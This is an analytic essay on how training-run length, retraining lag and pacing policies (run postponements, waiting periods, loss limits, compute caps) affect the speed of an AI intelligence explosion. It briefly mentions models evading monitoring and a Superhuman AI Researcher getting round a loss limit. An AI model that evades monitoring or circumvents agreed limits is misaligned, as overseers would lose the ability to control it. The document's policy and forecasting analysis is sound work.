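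Long reasoning consists of short steps, and the base model strongly influences how reliable each step is. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects itself, it completes 100 steps without an error 37 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step, that rises to 61 percent. Better pretraining could therefore improve a reasoning model more than one that answers at once, although reinforcement learning can also teach a model to find and fix its mistakes.

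However, better post-training has often mattered more than a better base. o3 easily beat GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI got a stronger model from less total compute by scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining loss would lead labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which suggests that they still have something to gain from it.

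The 2026 figures also leave open whether the base model is the main limit. If it were, OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration in loss should have produced a large acceleration in benchmark scores, but the scores sped up much less. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a new base might improve a model's quick answers a great deal but its long reasoning much less until the lab learns how to train it.

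OpenAI's spending suggests that it wanted gains from both pretraining and post-training. After relying on post-training for GPT-5, it pretrained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far and planned its largest reinforcement learning run for the same year.

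## Retraining time and the speed of self-improving AI research

So far, the wait for a new base model has only delayed when users benefit from a technique. The wait could matter more once AI systems do most of the research, because a model that a lab hasn't trained yet can't help design the next one. Some people conclude that self-improving AI could never move much faster than its training runs, but that depends on how far labs can shorten the runs and how much improvement is possible without a new one.

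### Steady progress and feedback loops

A constant lag does little harm to steady progress. If new techniques add 15 points a year on a benchmark index and each one reaches users a year late, users still gain 15 points a year, but they are always a year behind.

In a feedback loop, the lag reduces the growth rate itself. Let A be the research ability of the best AI system, and suppose that its improvement today depends on how good the system was a time τ ago, when the lab fixed the current design:

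dA/dt = a · A(t − τ)

Here a is the growth rate without a lag. If A grows exponentially at rate g, its value a time τ ago was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ), which gives

g = a · e^(−gτ)

With a = 1 per year and τ = 1 year, g falls from 1 to about 0.57, so research ability doubles every 15 months instead of every 8. These numbers and those in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Growth rate without a lag (per year) | Lag | Growth rate with the lag | Share that remains |
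|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 0.82 | 82% |
| 1 | 12 months | 0.57 | 57% |
| 10 | 3 months | 3.8 | 38% |
| 10 | 12 months | 1.75 | 17% |

The same retraining lag slows a fast self-improvement loop more than a slow one. With a one-year lag, a loop ten times as strong grows only about three times as fast.

In many models of self-improving AI, growth is faster than exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and software "goes to infinity" on a particular date, though in reality it would reach some limit first. A fixed lag rules out such a date, because during any period shorter than the lag, all the research comes from AI systems the lab already has, and they can do only a finite amount. Progress could still keep accelerating.

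Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* discusses a handicap that is less serious for a feedback loop than a fixed training time: AI that passes human level has to produce its own high-quality training data. This makes every step harder by about the same amount, so if each step would have been quicker than the one before, it still is. But a run that always takes three months fills a growing share of each step as everything else speeds up.

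### Spending efficiency on shorter runs

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's research note on retraining, expects runs to get shorter. When training becomes twice as efficient, a lab can train a better model with the same compute, or an equally good model with half the compute, which takes half the time on the same chips. After a fourfold gain, it can do both, using one doubling for a better model and the other for a shorter run.

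Davidson's central estimate is that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software must double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast, though the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. If each cycle also includes retraining, the training run must take half as long too, which requires a sixth doubling. By the time progress is eight times as fast, software has doubled 18 times instead of 15, and a 100-day run has shrunk to 12.5 days.

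If software must double N times before the pace of software progress doubles, each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, the infinite series of doublings takes a total of 1/(1 − 2^(−1/N)) months.

| N without retraining | N with retraining | Months without | Months with | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 10% |
| 5 | 6 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 19% |
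| 2 | 3 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 71% |

Retraining thus adds little delay in the central case and a lot in the fastest case, where N goes from one to two. Davidson reaches the same conclusion and estimates the central delay at about 20 percent.

This version assumes that research stops while a model trains. In practice researchers keep working during training, so the delay should be smaller. The starting figure of five is also weakly supported. The forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that all the empirical work on this question has relied on flawed data and models.

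### The spreadsheet models

Forethought's note also includes two spreadsheet models in which the delay is much longer. Both begin just after a lab has used a 100-day run of 10²⁹ operations to train an AI that can do all of the lab's research. Algorithmic efficiency is then doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as when Davidson wrote the note in early 2025. In one model, every improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, the lab spends half its compute on research and half on continually training the same AI.

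The table gives the months until software goes to infinity. Davidson also ran the retraining model for three of the four cases with a first run of 30 days. Cases lower in the table start with faster doublings and also accelerate more quickly.

| N | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
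| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the central case, with N = 3, retraining stretches five months to sixteen. With a 30-day first run it takes ten.

The first run matters so much because better algorithms don't make training already done more valuable. With unchanged algorithms, half the lab's chips would need 200 days to repeat a 100-day run, but only 60 days to repeat a 30-day one. According to the note's table, total effective training reaches 2.5 times its starting level after 100 days and 13 times after 200. These figures are rough, since the note's text gives multiples of more than 3 and 100. Some of the slowdown may also come from splitting compute between research and training, although Davidson starts both models with the same 35-day doubling time.

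The earlier formula gives a far smaller delay than the spreadsheet, in which retraining more than triples the time. For N = 3 and a first doubling of 1.2 months, the formula gives 5.8 months without retraining and 7.5 months with it, an increase of 30 percent.

The two methods disagree because they make different assumptions about the years before full automation. In the theoretical method, labs shorten their runs as research speeds up, so a 100-day run takes only ten days by the time progress is ten times as fast. The spreadsheet starts with progress already ten times as fast and runs still taking 100 days. Davidson considers the spreadsheet the better guide if automation arrives suddenly, and the theoretical method better if it arrives gradually.

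Recent history fits the spreadsheet's starting point a little better. The largest runs have taken about three months since 2023, even though benchmark scores began rising almost twice as fast in 2024. But labs had little reason to shorten their runs while most of the gains came from post-training. Also, a lab whose frontier models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as most of Anthropic's did in 2026, could already train them in weeks.

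### Retraining in a larger simulation

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses the rule for getting from N to N + 1 in a simulation with many possible values for each uncertain quantity. The simulation starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The company's compute stays constant from then on.

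Retraining made almost no difference. The probability of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57 percent with retraining and 56 percent without. For ten years of progress, it was 19 percent with retraining and 17 percent without. These differences may be due to chance, since the paper's main results, which also leave out retraining, are 57 and 18 percent. But retraining can also raise these probabilities in the model, because a lab can let its training runs get longer when progress is slowing, and progress then slows more gradually.

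One reason for the tiny effect is that the simulation usually accelerates more gently than Davidson's central estimate implies. The paper uses r for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and p for the number of times the pace doubles when the amount of parallel research labor doubles. When r is above 1,

1/N = p × (1 − 1/r)

The median values are r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, which give N = 20. Raising N from 20 to 21 changes very little. Yet the paper also gives five as its rough median for N, and p = 0.3 would produce that only if r were 3. So the simulation is weak evidence about how retraining would affect a fast explosion.

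In about 40 percent of the simulated cases, r is below 1, so progress slows down and the retraining rule reduces the slowdown. The simulation also doesn't model how retraining affects the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation initially makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and say that this estimate already allows for training time. Under their retraining rule, an eightfold increase in pace would require a three-month run to shrink to about 11 days.

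### How far labs can shorten a run

Davidson adds that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if labs can't spread training over enough chips. Training is partly serial. A model has to process one batch of text and adjust its weights before starting the next, because each adjustment depends on the one before. Within each batch, the text also has to pass through the model's layers in order.

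Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated the shortest possible run. A simplified model with L layers performs 4L matrix multiplications in sequence for each batch, counting the pass forward through the layers and the pass back. If each takes at least a time t, and the lab trains on D tokens in batches of b, then

minimum run length = 4 × L × t × (D/b)

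They take t to be about 9 microseconds and L to be 100, so each batch needs at least 3.6 milliseconds. The K2 Team's flagship model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, in some 444,000 batches of about 34 million tokens each. Its minimum training time would be less than half an hour.

No lab could get near that minimum, because long before a run gets that short, chips spend so much time exchanging data that much of their computing power is wasted. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate the size of the largest run that avoids this problem, which grows with the square of the time available. The table applies their rule to shorter runs, using their estimates for 2024 chips and networks.

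| Run length | Largest efficient run, ordinary networks | Largest efficient run, fastest networks |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 10²⁸ operations | 10³⁰ operations |
| 30 days | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |
| 9 days | 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ |

A lab that uses efficiency gains to shorten its training runs also needs fewer operations for each run. Making a run ten times shorter this way cuts its size tenfold, but it cuts the size of the largest run the chips can do efficiently a hundredfold. On the fastest networks, Davidson's run of 10²⁹ operations could therefore shrink from about three months to nine days before the chips lost much efficiency. On ordinary networks, it would be too large even at three months.

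These limits could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. They assume batches of four million tokens and grow with the square of the batch size, so the K2 Team's larger batches would raise them about 70-fold. Mixture-of-experts designs lower them. Still, the calculation suggests that known technology could make runs several times shorter, but that runs can't keep getting shorter indefinitely.

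Larger batches are the most direct way to use more chips, up to a point called the critical batch size. Below that point, doubling the batch size roughly halves the number of steps needed to learn the same amount. Above it, extra text adds little because the batch already gives a good estimate of how the model's weights should change. In a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018, the progress from one step is proportional to 1/(1 + B/b), where b is the batch size and B is the critical size. A step makes half the maximum progress when b = B and 91 percent when b = 10B, so using ten times the chips to go from B to 10B would make the run only 1.8 times as fast.

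Developers don't always use the largest batch they could. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size by starting short training runs from saved copies of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. They then trained the smaller model again, doubling the batch twice as the critical size grew. The retrained model reached a slightly lower loss than the original with 43 percent fewer steps. If each step took as long as before, a similar saving would cut a three-month run to about 52 days. A lab can't keep doubling the batch for further savings, though, because the critical size stops growing.

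Larger runs can use larger batches. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites evidence that the critical batch size grows with compute, mainly because bigger runs use more data. Merrill and colleagues cite earlier findings that it grows with the square root of the amount of data. In that case, a run with four times as much data could use batches twice as large but would still need twice as many steps. Adding chips would then not stop runs from taking longer as they grow, unless each step also became faster.

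Scarce data could make the time limit much tighter. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) studied models that train on the same text many times, which labs may have to do as they run out of good human writing. Small batches worked best, probably because their noisier updates keep the model from memorizing the text. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had a loss of 2.98 with batches of 64 sequences and 3.12 with batches of 512.

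Training with small batches takes many steps. Min extrapolated to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of unique text and found that the best training run would take 214 passes over the data, 340 million steps and 22.6 years on 6,144 chips. In a simulation, eight times as much model parallelism made training 3.75 times as fast, cutting it to about six years, and adding more chips didn't help. The largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, and Min treats the 22.6 years as an illustration. Instead of waiting that long, a lab would use bigger batches and accept a worse model, which was also the better choice under short deadlines in Min's experiments. But a lab in an intelligence explosion would be under extreme time pressure, so it might have to give up more quality than Davidson's rule allows for.

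### Continuing, starting again or doing neither

The spreadsheet assumes that a lab never discards earlier training, so each new operation adds to what the AI already has. This assumption holds only for improvements that can be added to the existing model. Ege Erdil made a version of Davidson's model in which the lab must train every new model from scratch. Forethought's note links to this version but doesn't give its results.

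A rough calculation suggests that training from scratch would mostly delay the start of an intelligence explosion. After 60 days in Davidson's model, each new operation is worth four of the original ones. A lab that started again at that point with half its chips would need another 50 days to match the first model, so its researchers would have no better AI until day 110. If the lab instead continued training the first model, effective training would already have reached 2.5 times its initial level by day 100. The penalty for restarting shrinks as algorithms improve. Once they are 100 times as efficient, half the chips can repeat the first run in two days, and there is little reason to preserve the old model.

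Gains that need no pretraining work in the opposite direction. Davidson regards the spreadsheet without retraining as a fair description of better prompting, tools, quantization and perhaps fine-tuning, and says that large gains of this kind could permit a very fast explosion without a new run. The delay equation gives a sense of their value. If half of the loop's strength comes from changes that take effect immediately, it becomes

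g = a × (½ + ½ · e^(−gτ))

With a = 1 and τ = 1 year, growth is 0.74 a year instead of 0.57, so the immediate changes recover about two-fifths of the growth lost to the lag. The assumption that the immediate share is one half is arbitrary. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3, apparently on one base model, suggests that this share can be high for a year or so, but the later gains on that base were smaller.

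Post-training also takes time because reinforcement learning has its own sequence of steps. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that larger batches and a retuned learning rate cut the time to reach a target score by up to 29 percent on the same hardware. A 29 percent cut would shorten a two-month run by about two and a half weeks.

### Lasting brakes

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects the frictions to persist however good AI becomes at research. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, he predicts that AI will become central to building AI but that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving a single number such as the loss, while a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could find useful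 work for 300. He concludes that the final bottleneck will be "the intuition of the best few researchers (and time to run experiments)."

Lambert cites Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that when only part of a job gets faster, the rest limits the overall gain. The same rule applies to training runs. Suppose a lab spends nine months on research for each new model and three on pretraining it. If AI makes the research ten times as fast and pretraining still takes three months, the cycle drops from 12 months to 3.9, which is about three times as fast. Even if the research took no time, the cycle would be only four times as fast.

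However, faster researchers could get more done in each cycle. Ten times as much research in nine months might make the next model much better, even if it didn't come any sooner. Amdahl's law limits how often new base models appear but not how much each one improves on the last.

Lambert's other main argument is the "complexity brake", an idea he takes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that further progress gets harder as researchers understand more about intelligence. Davidson and Houlden include a similar effect in r, which falls as improvements become harder to find. They give a probability of about 40 percent that r is below 1, which would produce roughly the future Lambert expects. So this part of the disagreement is about the value of r, which nobody has measured well.

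Training time raises a question that r doesn't capture, namely how much work a lab can do at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard models let any number of additional researchers speed up progress. Real experiments consist partly of calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

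1. The technology for working in parallel improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers. The usual conclusions about an explosion then hold.
2. It improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on. An explosion still happens, but takes longer.
3. It improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

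Davidson's rule is closest to the first case, because one doubling of efficiency always halves the length of a run. If halving a run took three doublings instead, five doublings would become eight rather than six, and the series that took 7.7 months without retraining would take about 12 months, or 56 percent longer. Trammell regards the speed at which parallel work improves as an open empirical question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small model cheaper to train, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

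In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to argue for a large speedup. They describe a lab with the same total compute as today's labs but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this lab to make far less progress than today's labs should also expect a lab with huge numbers of fast AI researchers to make far more. This is a good reason to think that faster researchers would help, but it doesn't settle how much they would help with training. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast has 30 times as much thinking time during a training run, but the chips don't finish the run any sooner.

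The difference matters most for the boldest forecasts. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, AI research eventually runs 100 times as fast, even counting the time to train the models. Lambert calls this very unlikely in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that AI systems better than the best human researchers could do every part of the work, including the messy parts that Lambert emphasizes. In the scenario, such systems speed up research about 25-fold at first, though Greenblatt considers some of the scenario's numbers too aggressive.

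At 25 times the usual speed, a year's progress takes 15 days, so a three-month pretraining run would span six years' worth of progress. At 100 times, a year's progress takes less than four days, and the same run would span 25 years' worth. Speedups of this size require much shorter runs, very large gains from post-training, or base models that improve enormously from one run to the next.

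## Postponing a pretraining run on purpose

If pretraining schedules hold back AI progress, a lab should be able to slow its own progress by starting a run later. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next run by at least six weeks for safety reasons. Forecasters who modeled the effect found that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

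Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the postponement on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a full stop to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but argues that labs need to slow down enough to handle the risks.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It had decided that these models required better security and better alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend, and it delayed the run mainly to gain time to improve both. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend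 the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Smaller-scale research continued. But Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment and related work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The reassignment could slow its capabilities research more than the postponed run does.

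Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A lab with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on post-training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Outsiders can't easily check, because labs don't publish their training schedules. In November, Anthropic had an unreleased model with a lower loss than any it had released, so it had a model to work on during those weeks.

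### How six weeks could shrink to three days

The median estimate of two to three days comes from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. He points out that Anthropic delayed a run without stopping its research.

A training run is only part of the work that makes models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) also lists experiments on algorithms and data, the production and filtering of training data, and the use of existing models to help with this work. Anthropic can continue these activities while the run is postponed, and can use the idle chips for some of them. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) distinguishes a pause in frontier training runs from one that also stops small-scale research on capabilities. Anthropic's postponement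 is narrower than either, because it applies to one run.

The AI Futures Project's model also uses a fixed forecast of compute growth. ronbodkin (2026), who built a variant of the model for *AI Takeoff*, puts this growth at about 180 percent a year and notes that it doesn't respond to AI progress. Postponing a run in the model therefore wouldn't reduce the compute available for later research.

The postponed run may also produce a better model. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimated, they become about 13 percent more efficient in six weeks. If Anthropic postpones the design freeze too, the January run can use the new methods. If it has already frozen the design, they must wait for the following run. That run doesn't have to start late, though, so the postponement may have little lasting effect on Anthropic's models.

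Anthropic's researchers will still get the new model's help six weeks later than planned. Suppose that this model would make research 6 percent faster than the models they already have. Over 42 days, they would lose 0.06 × 42 = 2.5 days of progress, which is within Lifland's range. These numbers are an illustration and not the AI Futures Project's calculation, but they show how much depends on the new model's advantage:

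| How much the new model speeds up research | Progress lost in six weeks |
|---|---|
| 6% | 2.5 days |
| 20% | 8 days |
| 50% | 21 days |

A small delay is therefore plausible if post-training keeps improving the existing models nearly as fast as a new base model would. If Anthropic has already got most of the improvement it can from its current base models, the loss would be larger.

The AI Futures Project's model may leave out much of this difference. Its estimates for another policy apply a delay to "every incremental model improvement", which suggests that it represents progress as a stream of small improvements rather than a series of new base models. Such a model has no long gaps in which new techniques are held back until the next run. It would tend to understate the importance of any single run, so its result is weak evidence that run timing doesn't matter.

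Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay in releasing a model could hurt Anthropic in its race with OpenAI while hardly changing when AI becomes dangerously capable.

### Waiting before a new model can do research

Amodei also proposed making labs wait after training a more capable model before they use it to improve future models, which wouldn't delay training itself. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI models help build their successors. Amodei suggests that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

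Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each new model that advances the frontier, as an experiment. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. During the wait, researchers can still use older models and can use the new one for work that isn't meant to improve capabilities.

Lifland estimates the effect on two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is as good at AI research as the best humans and can fully automate it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, later milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

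Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human ability.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| TED-AI | About 4 weeks | About 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
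| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

Later milestones are delayed by more than a single wait because every new model brings another one. Häggström simply adds up the waits, so six more generations of models with 14 days each would give a delay of 84 days. This assumes no progress during the waits. Gould and Bostock get less than half that delay because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

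How much an older model slows research depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose improvements in AI double the speed of research every D days, and researchers must use models that are w days old. Ignoring the feedback from slower progress, their research runs at 2^(−w/D) times the speed it would have with the newest model.

| Time for research speed to double | Loss from a 14-day wait | Loss from a 60-day wait |
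|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 3% | 11% |
| 60 days | 15% | 50% |
| 30 days | 28% | 75% |

As with retraining time, the same wait matters more as progress speeds up. This is one reason the delay grows between SAR and the later milestones, and feedback from weaker models is another. The illustration also helps explain why a 60-day wait is less than 60/14, or 4.3, times as effective as a 14-day one. With a doubling time of 60 days, the loss from the longer wait is about 3.4 times as large, and Gould and Bostock's delays differ by about the same factor. The match is this close partly by luck, because the doubling time would keep changing.

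A postponed run happens once, so its effect doesn't build up in this way unless the lab postpones later runs too. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Lifland assumes for his two-week and four-week delays that the lab keeps the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress, while Anthropic has promised only an experiment. For the longer wait, he assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous.

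All these figures come from simulations, and nobody has observed a delay of this kind. Gould and Bostock's results agree well with Lifland's, but this adds little support because both used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland stresses that his numbers are medians of wide distributions. Lifland and colleagues also warn that their latest update, which forecasts SAR in 2027, may contain modeling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

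Changing one assumption can delay TED-AI far more than the policies do. ronbodkin separates two kinds of research judgment: choosing small experiments whose gains will carry over to large models, and choosing measures that reflect real usefulness. In the original model, AI improves quickly at both. If it improves only one-sixth as fast at the second, TED-AI arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027, a 20-month difference that is about four times the largest delay in the table. Slower growth in AI ability would also make the loss from a 14-day wait smaller at any given time, but the loss would last longer.

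The simulations are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. A repeated wait probably slows self-improving research more than one postponed run does. This result comes from the feedback loop rather than the particular numbers chosen, but the exact ratio is much less certain. The effect also depends on which labs take part, because if only Anthropic waited, another lab could reach the milestone first.

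Even the longer waits are much shorter than Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock note that in his earlier essay he wrote about the benefits of gaining an extra year or two, which is about three to six times their 126 days.

### Techniques that accumulate behind a limit

Another way to slow progress is to limit how good the next base model may be. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes "common limits" for the industry, based on pretraining loss and other measures. Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

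*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting models with a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 to have further transformative abilities. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at its 2026 rate, its released models would enter that range around April 2027 and leave it by June.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine a simple version in which labs train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. Their main worry is an "overhang", a stock of improvements that labs have discovered but not yet used. Researchers would keep finding better training methods, and the limit would only stop labs from using them to train a better base model. If the labs later relaxed or broke the limit, they could quickly return close to the original trend. Other developers could also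 steal the unused methods or learn of them through leaks.

New pretraining techniques would have to wait in the same way, except that labs would cause the delay deliberately. If methods improve threefold a year and a limit lasts for a year, the first run afterwards gets three times as much effective training from the same compute. The rapid fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 may be partly an accidental example of this.

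A limit would probably slow some of the research too. Some flaws appear only in larger models, as the instability of hyper-connections did, so a lab that can't do large runs can't prove that a technique works at full scale. But labs could still do large runs as long as the loss stayed above the permitted minimum, and they could test new methods by using them to train equally good models with less compute. A limit on loss would therefore leave much of the accumulation in place.

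Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, calls loss an "excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage summarizes them:

1. Loss doesn't register improvements from reinforcement learning, so models can become much more capable without approaching the limit.
2. A lab can change the number through the way it sets up training or formats the test.
3. A limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous than pretraining.

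Lorica reports that Kaplan also warns that labs could use the delay to find better ways to train models, which is the accumulation argument again. Anthropic favors using several measures together, including overall capability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of the second problem. A model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gave Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing that letter would be infinite, and it would never reach the limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but developers might use subtler ones involving the training data, the tokenizer or a different training objective. Even a change made in good faith, such as multi-token prediction, could make it unclear how to apply the limit.

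Another difficulty, Davidmanheim notes, is that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to a shared limit than they are. Larsen and colleagues consider this problem manageable and think an outside organization could fairly easily create a common test for all labs.

They take the gap around reinforcement learning more seriously, because today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher. Such a system could then find ways to build smarter AI without crossing the limit on loss.

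Despite these objections, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal. They argue that if techniques accumulate under a limit, the limit is harmful only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the extra time prevents. The burst might never come if labs keep the limit in place or lift it gradually. They also think labs could address loopholes by amending the standard as problems appeared and later adding limits on other kinds of training. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz sees an advantage over limits on compute, because loss also falls when a lab learns to use its compute more efficiently, and such gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

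The strength of these replies depends on how long the delay lasts. A few months could be valuable if researchers used them to solve a specific problem, such as securing a model's weights before training it. A delay would be less valuable if they needed several years, because unused methods would accumulate and the temptation to use them would grow.

Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better pretraining methods. A related proposal from the same group would limit the share of a lab's compute that goes to improving capabilities. This share starts at 64 percent in Dean and Larsen's example. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping it at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, far longer than the delay their group estimates from postponing a run.

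A compute cap slows the discovery of techniques as well as their use, but it also creates an overhang, because a lab could quickly move its chips back to capabilities research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They favor combining the two if that is politically feasible, because a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when each new model would speed up research more.
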